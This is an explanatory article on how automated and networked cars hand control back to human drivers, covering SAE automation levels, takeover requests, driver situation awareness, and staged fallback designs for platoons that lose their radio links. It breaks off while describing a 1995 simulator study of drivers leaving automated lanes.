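# Handing control back to the driver in automated and networked driving

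## Automation levels, takeover requests and networked driving

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads and in certain traffic, but need a person in the driver's seat to take over when they reach their limits. Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz launched in Germany in 2022 and dropped from its cars in January 2026, worked this way. Suppose a driver is reading while the system drives at 60 km/h in slow motorway traffic, and it meets a situation it cannot handle. It issues a takeover request by showing a message on the instrument cluster and the central screen, turning on red lights in the steering wheel, tightening the seat belt and sounding a chime. The driver then has ten seconds to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights, stops in its lane and contacts the emergency services. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi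 and Neurauter, 2025) reports that the system could not pull over to the shoulder.

Those ten seconds are the time budget, the time between the request and the moment the driver must be in control. At 60 km/h the car covers about 170 metres in that time. At 130 km/h, the speed up to which UN rules now allow such systems, it would cover about 360. Whether a person who was reading can become a competent driver over that distance depends on people as much as on cars. Taking over becomes harder if cars also exchange data by radio and act on it, because the car may have been handling the situation with information the driver never had.

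### Who must respond when the automation cannot continue

SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries, publishes the scale usually used to classify automated cars. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). A car's behaviour on the road is a poor guide to its level. In a one-page chart for the public, SAE International (2021) uses the same words to describe the features of Levels 3 and 4, saying that both can drive the vehicle under limited conditions. The two levels differ in who must respond when the automation cannot continue.

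At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take back the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary. Under the definitions in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 2 system can miss an obstacle without being broken, because noticing obstacles is the driver's job. At Level 3, the car does the whole driving task under set conditions, including watching the road. The driver may look away but must take over when asked, and the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. At Level 4, the car reaches a safe state without a human, and anyone on board is a passenger.

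The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) includes who responds in its one-line summaries of the levels. It summarizes Level 3 as automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" and Level 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk", though SAE warns that these summaries are not the definitions. At Level 3, a driver who is reading need not watch the traffic but must still notice if the car has plainly broken down, even without an alert.

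A Level 3 car may also be able to stop by itself, as Drive Pilot did. This is called a minimal risk manoeuvre: what the car does, usually slowing to a stop, when nobody takes over. Having this ability does not make a Level 3 car Level 4. SAE International explains that a Level 3 system might reach a safe stop where the road has a clear shoulder but fail to where there is none, so nobody can rely on it in every case. A Level 4 car may well also end up stationary in its lane, but its designers never counted on a human to prevent that.

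Automation levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. BMW has sold a 7 Series with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 system, so a driver may have to watch the road for one stretch of a trip and be free to read on the next. A driver who loses track of which system is on has mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions the car is performing.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover starts before the driver knows about it, when the car detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for or that one of its parts has failed. The 2021 taxonomy gives an example of each. In the first, a traffic-jam system comes upon a crash scene that it cannot steer around. In the second, a radar sensor fails, and the car requests a takeover while it slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. If the car does not detect the problem, it makes no request, and the result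 is a silent failure.

A takeover request has to reach a driver who is not watching the road or thinking about driving. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, surveyed the experiments and found that most combined a picture or text with a sound. Any single type of signal can be missed. A driver who is looking at something else or talking can still feel a vibrating seat, for example, but thick clothing or a rough road can mask the vibration. This is one reason to combine several signals.

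The driver then looks up, puts down anything they were holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. In almost all the experiments in the survey, steering or pressing a pedal also switched the automation off. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input.

The driver still has to build up situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. The driver needs to know, for example, where the car behind is, whether the left lane is free and why the car handed back control before he or she can choose sensibly between braking, steering around something and carrying on. It then takes time for the driving to become steady. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) reports one simulator study at 70 mph in which this last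 step alone took drivers 35 to 40 seconds.

These steps overlap, and a driver can do them in a bad order, for instance by reflexively reaching for the wheel well before understanding the scene. Because a driver can take over quickly but badly, researchers measure takeover quality separately from takeover time. Takeover quality is how safely the person drives afterwards, judged for example by lane keeping, braking force or closeness to a collision. Morgan and colleagues note that "handover" tends to mean the staged period in which the car gives up control and "takeover" the moment when the driver has it, though authors often use the two words interchangeably.

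The time available for a takeover depends on what triggered it. Some takeovers are planned. A system built for motorway traffic jams will need the driver when the jam clears or the exit approaches, and a car with a map can give notice of an exit well ahead. Others are unplanned, such as when the car comes upon a crash or its radar fails. Morgan and colleagues expect handovers after a malfunction or a surprise to happen "in a context of crisis", when the driver has the most to work out and the least time to do it.

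### Who starts the change of control

SAE's levels describe the role that a system's design assigns to the driver, which may differ from what the driver is doing. In SAE's example, a person who stops watching the road while a speed-control system is on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is sensible for a standard, but it makes the levels less useful for predicting how a takeover will go, since the outcome depends on what the person was doing just before it.

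Lu and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, built their framework to fill this gap. They split driving into three tasks (steering, speed control and monitoring) and record who is performing each at a given moment. Monitoring by the driver runs on a scale from 0, for someone asleep at the wheel, to 1, for someone fully aware of the traffic. This gives five driving states:

- State 1: the driver does everything.
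- State 2: the car controls either speed or steering and the driver does the rest.
- State 3: the car controls both and the driver watches all the time.
- State 4: the car controls both and the driver watches some of the time.
- State 5: the car controls both and the driver does not watch at all.

States 3, 4 and 5 can all occur in the same car with the same system switched on. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be in State 3 but enters State 4 with every look at a phone. A nervous owner of a Level 3 car may stay in State 3 for the whole trip. This matters for research because an experiment "on Level 3" could have tested either kind of driver, and Lu and colleagues found that reports were often vague about what participants had been doing before they took over.

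A change from one state to another is called a monitoring transition if only the driver's attention changes, and a control transition if steering or speed control passes between the driver and the car. The driver who was reading in the traffic jam has to go from State 5 to State 1, which requires both changes at once. Some designers have tried to split the handover into steps, either by prompting the driver to pay attention before returning control or by returning steering and speed control one after the other. Such systems tested by 2016 had not significantly improved driving or comfort.

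The framework sorts control transitions by who starts them, who is driving afterwards, and whether the change was optional.

| Who starts it | Who drives afterwards | Optional? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Yes | Switching off speed control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | No | Noticing a failure that produced no warning |
| Driver | Car | Yes | Switching on speed control |
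| Driver | Car | No | Handing over during a heart attack |
| Car | Driver | No | A takeover request |
| Car | Car | No | Emergency braking when the driver does not react |

A driver who decides to take over is usually ready to drive, because making that decision already involved looking at the road. A driver who receives a takeover request has not prepared in this way. Lu and colleagues conclude that whichever party is in control should first make sure that the other is able to drive. To meet this demanding requirement, a Level 3 car needs some estimate of driver readiness, meaning the driver's ability at that moment to resume control safely within the time budget. A countdown does not provide that estimate.

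An unannounced failure is worse because the driver has to start the transition, and can do so only after noticing that something is wrong. At Level 2, watching for such failures is the driver's ordinary duty. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to be in State 5, and a driver who is not looking at the road cannot notice that the car has failed to detect an obstacle. How long drivers need to detect such a failure was still an open question when Lu and colleagues wrote.

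The scheme covers only transitions that succeeded, so the table has no row for a driver who sleeps through the request. It also leaves out urgency, so a planned exit from the motorway and a sudden radar failure fall into the same row. The researchers left urgency out deliberately because they saw no clear line between urgent and non-urgent cases, since so much depends on the road, the visibility and the driver's reactions.

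### What a network adds

Networked driving supplements the car's own sensors with data from other vehicles and from the roadside. In vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, vehicles exchange data directly by radio, so a car can receive the speed and braking of other vehicles, including one hidden behind a lorry. Roadside transmitters can add information about roadworks, a closed lane or a crash around the next bend.

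Networked driving should help with takeovers at first. If a car is travelling at 130 km/h and its sensors detect a crash blocking the road 200 metres ahead, it has less than six seconds before it reaches the crash. A radio message received a kilometre before the crash gives it nearly 28 seconds, so a takeover that would have been unplanned becomes a planned one. However, a driver who looks up at that point sees an open road and no reason for the alarm.

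How much a car needs network data determines what happens if its radio is switched off. A connected car loses some early warnings but otherwise drives as before, because its own sensors keep it safe, while a network-dependent car has to change how it drives quickly. SAE International similarly reserves "autonomous" for systems that work self-sufficiently and calls those that depend on outside communication "cooperative".

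Speed control illustrates the difference between connected and network-dependent cars. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead using the car's own sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses data from other vehicles, which allows shorter gaps because the car can react to braking further ahead. Engineers express the gap as a time gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. At 100 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds is about 42 metres, and one of half a second is about 14 metres. A line of vehicles following one another this closely is a platoon. If the cars need the messages to drive safely 14 metres apart, they are network-dependent while they are in the platoon, though the same cars might be merely connected when driving alone.

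Platoons also make it harder to decide who should start a takeover. In the Delft framework, a driver who joins one may have to hand control to the car so that it can coordinate with the others. Lu and colleagues also give close following in a fast platoon as an example of a bad moment for a driver to take control, because the automation then drives better than the person.

Most cars with automation today do not depend on V2V data. Most are Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road. In China, Level 2 systems had a penetration of 70.5 per cent in passenger vehicles, according to ministry data from July cited in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The three Level 3 systems that Hua and colleagues compared required a divided highway, a speed of no more than 50 or 60 km/h and a driver visible to the cabin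 camera, but not a radio link to other cars. Experimenters studied drivers entering and leaving automated lanes in the late 1990s, but for an automated highway that did not exist, and in 2016 Lu and colleagues still described platoons as future traffic. Accounts of drivers in network-dependent traffic are therefore partly projections from research on people in self-contained cars.

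## The argument that a driver in networked traffic becomes useless

The driver of a car in a platoon sits behind controls that respond to events he or she cannot see, faster than he or she could respond to them. One can argue from this that the driver has no useful job left. The argument has five steps:

1. Networked cars act on more data, and act sooner, than a person can perceive.
2. The driver therefore cannot check the car's decisions in time to change them.
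3. The driver's supervision is therefore empty, although the driver still counts as the fallback.
4. A network failure takes away the data and demands the driver at the same moment.
5. The driver therefore cannot serve as the fallback.

The first three steps would be harmless by themselves. People ride in lifts without being able to check the controller, and nobody expects them to operate the lift when it fails. But drivers of cars that rely on takeovers are expected to take control when the automation fails.

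This five-step version combines claims from several sources, none of which contains the whole argument. Gerla, Lee and colleagues (2014) come closest in *Internet of Vehicles*. They describe future traffic in which cars pool their sensor readings and coordinate with one another while the people inside do other things. They write that a malicious attack on such a network could be deadly because "there is no standby control" and the driver, who "may be surfing the web", has no chance to intervene within a split second. Lee, Gerla and colleagues (2016) repeat the passage in a longer journal version, also titled *Internet of Vehicles*. In both papers, the researchers use the point as a reason to secure the communications and do not go on to question the driver's role as fallback.

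The 2014 paper also contains something like step 4. If an earthquake knocks out the mobile and roadside networks, Gerla and colleagues expect human drivers to take over some functions after a "gray period", in which the cars must cope alone, with information only about their immediate neighbours. But these are non-safety functions, such as advanced processing of sensor data, and the drivers take them over gradually. Drivers in a platoon that lost its radio link at 100 km/h would have far less time to take over.

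### How much sooner networked cars can act

Step 1 is well supported for cars that follow one another closely. Dressler, Klingler and colleagues estimate in *Cooperative Driving and the Tactile Internet* that cars need fresh data on one another's position, speed and acceleration about ten times a second to keep gaps of less than 5 metres. In a platoon of ten cars that all exchange data directly, each car would receive 90 messages a second. The total across a large network could reach 10,000 a second, but that is the load on the radio network, and no single car has to act on all of it.

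The bigger advantage is that the car can receive data from cars farther ahead. Without radio, when the first car in a line brakes, the fifth car's sensors detect nothing until the cars in between have slowed in turn. If the fifth car receives the first car's signal directly by radio, it can start braking at almost the same moment. The person in the fifth car still has to wait for the brake lights ahead.

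This is what makes short gaps possible, and some arithmetic shows how little time they leave. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed *v*, a distance *d* apart, and brake equally hard. If the car behind starts braking *t* seconds late, it travels an extra distance of *v* × *t* before it stops. It avoids a collision only if that extra distance is no more than *d*, so *t* can be no more than *d* / *v*, which is the time gap. The time gap is therefore also the longest delay that the car behind can afford. Dressler and colleagues give typical minimum gaps for four ways of following another car, from which the delays follow:

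| How the car follows | Gap at 100 km/h | Longest affordable delay |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives | 55 m | 2 s |
| ACC with radar | 28 m | 1 s |
| CACC with data from the car ahead | 16 m | 0.6 s |
| CACC with data from the leader as well | 5 m | 0.18 s |

Even a driver who was watching the road with a foot over the brake could not reliably react in 0.18 seconds, and a driver who was reading could not do so at all.

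However, the network does not always deliver messages on time. Dressler and colleagues cite a study in which the European standard for vehicle radio met a 200-millisecond deadline in fewer than a fifth of cases, and they attribute such shortfalls to congestion on the radio channel. Step 1 therefore describes a requirement for following this closely, which cars may not meet on crowded roads. This also makes step 4 more pressing, since the network can fail without an earthquake if too many cars transmit at once.

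### Why people supervise automation badly

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the same point as step 2 about computers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors more quickly than the operator, the operator cannot check in real time whether the decision is correct, and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

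Her ironies concern that operator. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the operator an odd collection of the hardest tasks. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets out of practice, but still has to step in when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a machine that almost always works, which people do badly. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, an editorial that applies the ironies to cars, concludes that all of the predicted shortfalls have since occurred. It cites a 1997 study in which automated driving greatly reduced drivers' workload and also their readiness to intervene in an emergency.

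Researchers call such a driver "out of the loop", meaning that he or she is no longer continuously observing the road, deciding what to do and adjusting the controls. Merat and Louw (2020) write in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* that people who leave a task to automation for a long time monitor it less, lose situation awareness, become drowsy, and eventually lose the skill to do the task themselves.

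Merat and Louw also describe a simulator experiment in which they and their colleagues made the automation fail silently. In one drive the participants had to read words on road signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other they also had to do a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often when they had been doing the screen task.

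Casner, Hutchins and Norman expected trouble of this kind in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), drawing on experience with cockpit automation. Airline pilots train for the moment when the automation hands back control, but, as Banks, Eriksson and colleagues point out in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, car buyers generally do not. In their study, 12 people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on public roads in England for about 40 minutes.

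Eleven of the 12 drove hands-free for at least a minute, long enough to trigger a message telling them to hold the wheel. One of them seemed to be watching the traffic but missed the message for 15 seconds, looked confused when a chime followed, and took the wheel only after a safety driver in the passenger seat intervened. Four drivers showed mode confusion. In *Sub-systems on the road to vehicle automation*, Banks, Stanton and Harvey (2014) had already suggested a reason for such lapses, which is that automation can add to a driver's work by requiring them to watch the car's systems as well as the road.

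All this shows that people supervise automation poorly. Step 3 is the stronger claim that their supervision is worth nothing, and the Tesla study contains a counterexample. When Autopilot raised an alarm about a car stopped harmlessly in a turning lane, the driver had both hands on the wheel and promptly overrode Autopilot. But that driver could see what the Tesla was reacting to, which a driver in networked traffic often could not.

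At Level 3, step 3 hardly matters, because the driver is allowed to stop supervising anyway. The argument then depends on what happens when the driver has to take over again.

### A network model of the driver's role

Banks and Stanton, two ergonomics researchers, tried in 2017 to show how much an automated driving system depends on the driver's attention. They used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that treats people and machines as members of one team and maps how the team works in three networks:

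- The task network shows which jobs the team has to do and how they depend on one another.
- The social network shows which people and devices communicate.
- The information network shows what the team needs to know and which pieces of information go together.

Banks and Stanton built their information network from a systematic breakdown of driving into tasks and from what drivers had said in an earlier study. Analysts typically turn speech into such a network by linking the ideas that a speaker mentions in the same sentence.

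Analysts can break links in the networks to see what changes. Banks and Stanton did this to represent a driver who briefly turns to something unrelated to driving while the automation is on, and the structure of the system changed dramatically. They distinguish between a driver who is driving, one who is monitoring and one who is not driving at all. A glance at a phone can turn a monitoring driver into one who is not driving, and a Level 2 car has nobody else to monitor it.

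The analysis only partly supports step 3. It shows that the system depends on connections that run through the driver, but a map of connections does not include time or distance, so it cannot show whether a lapse would end in a crash. The lapse also involved human attention, with no loss of radio contact. An earlier simulator study by the same two researchers, *Contrasting models of driver behaviour in emergencies using retrospective verbalisations* (2015), is closer to actual behaviour. Drivers went through emergencies at different levels of automation and described their thinking afterwards. Their decisions followed a similar path at each level, but more automation weakened the links between the steps in their information processing.

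Banks, Stanton and colleagues, in *Distributed Cognition on the road*, later applied EAST to the whole road system, with and without connected automated cars. They scored the prominence of 13 participants, including drivers, vehicles and control-room staff, by counting the communications to and from each one and dividing by the number of other participants. Connecting the cars raised the drivers' score from 0.67 to 1.00 and the vehicles' score from 0.83 to 1.67. (The paper reports that the number of links rose from 43 to 45, but its scores imply a rise to 57.)

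Drivers' greater prominence in connected traffic doesn't necessarily count against the argument, because the score includes every message, whether or not the recipient has time to use it. A driver who gets more alerts scores higher even if they all come too late. Banks and colleagues warn that a failure in one part of the network could affect other parts, especially once people are used to the connected functions. They leave testing the network with broken links to future work.

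### Whether the driver needs the data stream

An anti-lock braking system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second. No driver can check these adjustments, but nobody concludes that the driver is useless. If the system fails, the driver can still press the pedal and stop, though with more risk of skidding.

Similarly, a driver who takes over needs a picture of the local traffic, which the windows and mirrors can provide. He or she does not need radio messages giving the speed of every nearby car ten times a second. People already drive at two-second gaps without any messages. Step 5 therefore does not follow from steps 1 to 3, because a driver who cannot check the car's work may still be able to drive the car.

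The objection holds only if the driver can understand the nearby traffic in time. Experiments on situation awareness suggest that this is harder than it sounds for someone who has been reading. The view may also be poor. A driver 5 metres behind a lorry sees mostly the back of it, and would not choose to drive that close without help.

The local picture does not support step 2 in every case either. A driver whose car brakes for a crash around the next bend cannot tell a good decision from a fault. Gerla and colleagues propose that the car fetch photos or video from vehicles facing the crash, so that the driver can judge whether to take control. This would help when there is time to look at them, but it needs the network, so the driver would lose it in the failure that step 4 describes.

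They also suggest showing live video from the lead car to drivers in the middle of a tightly packed convoy, to give them the impression of "being in control". The video would not shorten their reaction time, and it might well reassure them, which would give them less reason to stay alert.

The driver's view of nearby traffic is therefore enough to refute the argument at ordinary gaps, provided the driver has time to look up and take in the scene, but not at gaps too short for any human driver to keep safely.

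### Whether supervision means checking every decision

A taxi passenger can choose the destination, ask the driver to slow down, or end the trip without checking each movement of the steering wheel. A person in an automated car could supervise in the same way, which is roughly the role Bainbridge thought people could still have when a computer decides too fast for them to follow.

It also fits an old view of what people and machines do best. Merat and Louw reproduce a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951, which assigns quick responses and repetitive work to machines, and judgement and improvisation to people. On this view, it is no loss if a driver cannot match the car's reaction time, because the driver is there to judge and improvise. Critics object that the list treats the division of labour as fixed, which is a serious problem in driving, where a person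 may be a passenger one minute and have to steer the next.

Banks and Stanton (2016), in *Driver-centred vehicle automation*, used network analysis to argue that drivers can stay in the control loop if the automation acts on commands they initiate. Heikoop and co-authors offer a framework for "meaningful human control" of automated driving, in which people can direct a system without operating it from moment to moment. They still expect further automation to "inevitably" cause out-of-the-loop problems.

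This objection refutes step 3, and so also the claim that the driver is useless. A person who notices smoke or a sick child, or that the car is heading for the wrong town, can contribute without reacting quickly. But the objection does not refute step 5. Pressing a stop button requires very little situation awareness and works only if the car can still stop itself, whereas a fallback driver has to steer and brake in place of the car, within the time budget.

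Merat and Louw see the difference between these two kinds of authority as a design problem. They suggest that the longer the automation has been driving, the less authority people should have to take control. They also ask whether a car that is working properly should hand over to an impaired driver who requests it. A designer could reasonably let such a driver end the trip without letting them take the wheel.

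### Whether the car can fall back on its own sensors

Step 4 assumes that a car that loses the network can no longer drive itself, which is not true of a merely connected car. Even a car in a platoon may have radar as well as radio, so if the link fails it can in principle switch from CACC to ordinary ACC. In that case the driver does not have to take over at once, and step 4 is false.

A car that loses its link does need more room. Dressler and colleagues explain that a car relying on its own sensors cannot see past the vehicle in front, and that it must keep a gap comparable to a human driver's for traffic to remain stable. Gerla and colleagues report that trucks in a platoon need messages from front to rear to prevent oscillations, in which the following trucks repeatedly speed up and slow down. A car that loses its link 5 metres behind another therefore has to drop back to about 28 metres,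 the minimum for ACC at 100 km/h. If it slows to 10 km/h below the speed of the car ahead, opening the extra 23 metres takes about eight seconds.

If the car in front brakes hard at the start of those eight seconds, the car behind still has only 0.18 seconds to respond. No driver can react that quickly, and whether the car can depends on its fallback controller. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for very short gaps. Designers of a car that follows another at 5 metres cannot rely on the driver as the fallback for a lost link. The car has to open the gap without human help, as a Level 4 car would, even if it relies on a driver for everything else.

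Once the gap is wide enough, the car can issue an ordinary takeover request if it still needs to. Its driver is then in the same position as the driver of any other Level 3 car, and may still be unable to serve as the fallback. The car's own sensors may give only a few seconds' warning of a crash, and the driver may need longer than that to look up, understand the scene and act.

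## What happens when the network connecting the cars fails

Whether a car can open the gap on its own after losing its radio link depends on how it was keeping the gap before. ACC measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and tries to hold it at a target:

*d* = *d*₀ + *h* × *v*

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *h* is the time gap, and *d*₀ is the small distance, such as 2 metres, that remains when both vehicles have stopped. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the target distance at 100 km/h is about 35 metres. The controller speeds the car up if it is further back than the target or the vehicle ahead is pulling away, and slows it down if it is too close or closing in.

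Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) supplements radar with the acceleration that the vehicle ahead sends by radio. The message can contain the acceleration that vehicle's controller has just commanded, before the vehicle starts to slow and radar can detect the change. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, this extra input may make up about 80 per cent of the total control action. A car that loses it needs a larger time gap, which is "not instantly realizable".

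### Why a short gap becomes unstable without the data

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. If the leader briefly slows by 5 km/h, each following car should slow by no more than the one ahead. If each instead slowed by 10 per cent more than the one ahead, the eighth car in the line would slow by nearly 10 km/h.

A car needs the data to keep a short gap because it takes time to match a change of speed. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, put this lag at 1.2 seconds for their small test vehicles. Suppose a full-sized car with the same lag follows another at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the car ahead slows to 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 1.2 × 5 = 6 metres before the follower matches the new speed.

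With a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the required gap is also 6 metres shorter at the lower speed, so the follower settles at the right distance. With a time gap of 0.5 seconds, the required gap is only 2.5 metres shorter. The follower is therefore 3.5 metres too close and has to drop below 20 m/s to regain the distance. The next car in the line then meets a bigger drop in speed than the first follower did, and the disturbance grows.

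Radio data lets the following car start to slow sooner. When the link fails, the full delay returns while the gap to the car ahead is still short.

Cars in a string-stable platoon can still collide while a disturbance is dying away. Böhm and colleagues therefore also require each following car to settle at the new speed without overshooting it, a condition they take from earlier proofs by the control engineer Jan Lunze.

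### The first seconds after the link fails

A car travelling at 25 m/s, 5 metres behind another, has a time gap of 0.2 seconds. If the link fails just as the car ahead brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and the follower does nothing, the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × *t*² and the cars collide after about 1.3 seconds. The follower is then moving nearly 8 m/s (28 km/h) faster than the car it hits.

If both cars brake equally hard, a follower with a reaction delay of 1 second needs a gap of 25 metres at this speed. A driver who takes 7 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake needs 175 metres, 35 times the gap in this platoon.

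Stronger brakes give the follower slightly more time. If it can brake at 9 m/s² while the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it can start braking about 0.75 seconds late and still avoid a collision. But because it slows more sharply than the vehicle ahead, the next car has to brake harder still, and eventually a car farther back cannot brake hard enough.

Opening the gap takes much longer than braking. If the follower drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, it needs 10 seconds to widen the gap from 5 metres to 25, plus the time to slow down and speed up again. It can then tolerate a delay of 1 second, which is still too short for a driver who was reading.

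Widening the gaps is harder in a whole platoon. In a line of eight cars, each of the seven followers needs an extra 20 metres, so the last car must fall 140 metres further behind the leader. If each car drives 2 m/s slower than the one in front of it, every gap opens in 10 seconds, but the last car must slow to 11 m/s (40 km/h) on a motorway. If no car may drop more than 2 m/s below the leader's speed, the manoeuvre takes 70 seconds.

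Before any driver can help, the car must therefore brake within a fraction of a second when its own sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing, and it must widen the gap without forcing the cars behind into an emergency stop. It can issue the takeover request immediately as long as it keeps control in the meantime, which would give the driver those seconds to look up. A truck-platooning system designed for a simulator experiment used a similar order for ordinary exits. When the driver touched the brake or pressed the off button, the automation first increased the distance, then handed over steering and speed.

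### Designs that fall back in stages

Engineers call this kind of planned fallback graceful degradation. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* describes it as ranking a system's operating modes from most to least acceptable and choosing the best one still available after a failure. A platoon might switch from close following with full data to CACC at a longer gap, and then to ACC.

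One approach is to replace the missing data with an estimate. In *Multi-Technology Cooperative Driving*, Segata, Lo Cigno and colleagues describe a controller by Ploeg and colleagues (2015) that normally receives the intended acceleration of the car ahead by radio. If the messages stop, it estimates that car's acceleration from radar. This damps disturbances better than simply switching to ACC, but at small time gaps they still grow slightly along the line of cars. The method also works only for controllers that need data from just the car directly ahead. If a controller also uses the platoon leader's acceleration, radar can't measure it because other cars block the view.

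Segata and colleagues' SafeSwitch procedure instead tries to prevent all the data from disappearing at once. Each car numbers its messages and sends every one over three links: short-range vehicle radio, cellular radio and visible light from its lamps. The receiving car can then detect when one link has lost a message that arrived on another.

Each car keeps a record of the last ten messages, which cover about one second. It treats either of the radio links as failed when fewer than 80 per cent of the messages arrive, so three losses, or about 0.3 seconds of silence, are enough. It then increases its gap gradually and changes to a less demanding controller only when it has reached the new distance. To avoid switching back and forth, it waits until a link has worked properly for ten seconds before closing up again. In the simulations with several failures, the stages were as follows:

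| Working links | How the car follows | Target gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | CACC with data from the leader and the car ahead | 5 m |
| 2 | CACC with data from the car ahead, time gap 0.5 s | 16 m |
| 1 | CACC with data from the car ahead, time gap 1.2 s | 35 m |
| 0 | ACC, time gap 1.2 s | 35 m |

The last two rows have the same gap because a car with only one link left has already dropped back to a distance that ACC can handle, so it need not drop back further if it loses that link. The procedure also allows the car to hand control to a human driver at this stage, once it has reached the target gap.

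Segata and colleagues simulated eight cars at 100 km/h and compared SafeSwitch with a plain fallback, in which a car that loses its only link switches to ACC immediately. Both worked in normal traffic, though the plain fallback produced stronger braking and acceleration. They then made a vehicle in front of the platoon brake at 7 m/s² just after the failure. The cars avoided a collision with SafeSwitch but collided with the plain fallback, whether the failure affected one car or all the followers.

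The comparison is uneven because the SafeSwitch cars lost one link of three and kept receiving data while they moved apart, whereas the other cars lost all their data. The collisions also depended on the ACC settings. The researchers used common settings that correct the distance gently, which is comfortable in normal traffic but slow in an emergency. A more aggressive ACC might have avoided some of the crashes. Still, the simulations show that having radar and a working ACC is not enough to make a sudden switch safe.

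Segata and colleagues did not separately test the worst case, in which all three links fail almost together, because they expected the cars to behave as they did with the plain fallback. If so, a platoon with 5-metre gaps that loses every link just before an emergency stop would crash. They consider a complete failure of the communication electronics outside the scope of their work and compare it to engine or brake failure.

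Two other results show how a fallback can create its own problems. When all the followers widened their gaps at once, braking became stronger towards the back of the platoon, because each car had to widen its own gap while also compensating for the slowing of every car ahead. In the emergency stop, the hardest-braking car decelerated at about 8 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² at the front. The researchers suggest that the cars could use their remaining links to coordinate the widening.

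The other problem appeared when the platoon drove a simulated 3.2-kilometre circuit with realistic radio interference. The interference made the last car fall back, which was safer on the road but weakened the visible-light link, because that link worked only up to about 20 metres. Further radio losses then pushed the car back to the maximum gap.

#### Matching the gap to the quality of the link

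Many faults delay messages without stopping them. For these cases, Böhm and colleagues designed a controller that continuously adjusts the time gap. It adds the current message delay to the car's own lag and checks whether the data from the cars ahead gives enough warning to cover the total.

In this set-up, a follower uses data from the two cars ahead of it. Its total lag, which is its own lag plus the message delay, can be no more than its time gap plus that of the car directly ahead. If both gaps are 0.8 seconds, the limit is 1.6 seconds. The follower's own lag is 1.2 seconds, so it can tolerate a message delay of up to 0.4 seconds without dropping back. If the delay rose to 0.6 seconds, the most the design allows for, the follower would have to increase its time gap to 1 second.

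The researchers tested this on four simulated vehicles and then on four one-tenth-scale model cars, adding the delays artificially. When the delay first rose, the cars kept their distances and only changed how much weight they gave to the data from each car ahead. When it rose further, the last car dropped back, then closed up again when the link improved. Here a poor connection takes up some extra road space, and the driver may not notice.

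However, the model cars travelled at around 1 m/s, and the guarantee against collisions applies only once the delay is constant and the gaps have settled. Böhm and colleagues leave collision avoidance while the gap is changing to future work, but that is the dangerous period in the example of the car 5 metres behind another. They also have not yet developed a rule for telling a lasting loss of signal quality from a brief fluctuation, which a car needs to avoid moving back and forth every time the signal fluctuates.

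#### When the sensors fail as well

All these designs rely on radar or a similar sensor to measure the gap. Le Lann (2012), in *Integrated Safety and Efficiency in Intelligent Vehicular Networks*, asks what would happen if that sensor failed in a car travelling at 120 km/h, 3 metres (0.09 seconds) behind another, just as the vehicle ahead braked abruptly.

His answer, taken from aviation, is to give every safety-critical function a substitute built on different technology, so that one cause cannot disable both. He notes that airliners may have five altimeters based on three technologies. For cars in close formation, he proposes an additional short-range link between neighbours that can take over when the distance sensor fails. A driver could not be the substitute, because it has to take over before the cars touch.

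### How people drive when they leave a platoon

Once the car has opened the gap, the driver can take over in more ordinary conditions. Researchers have studied how well people do this after riding in a platoon, but mainly for planned exits. The most detailed experiments come from the 1990s, when the US government was exploring an Automated Highway System in which cars would travel in strings under automatic control.

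In *Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control*, Bloomfield, Buck and colleagues (1995) tested 60 drivers in the Iowa Driving Simulator, which had a real car body on a moving platform. Thirty-six were aged 25 to 34, and 24 were 65 or older. Each made six trips in the middle car of a string of three. Cars in the automated lane travelled at 105, 129 or 153 km/h, depending on the group, and the time gap between them was 1, 0.25 or 0.0625 seconds. At 129 km/h, the shortest gap was just over 2 metres.

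After two to four minutes, a tone and a spoken message told the driver to take control. The exit was then 60 seconds away. The driver had to hold the wheel and press a pedal, then cross two lanes of ordinary traffic averaging about 89 km/h and leave the motorway.

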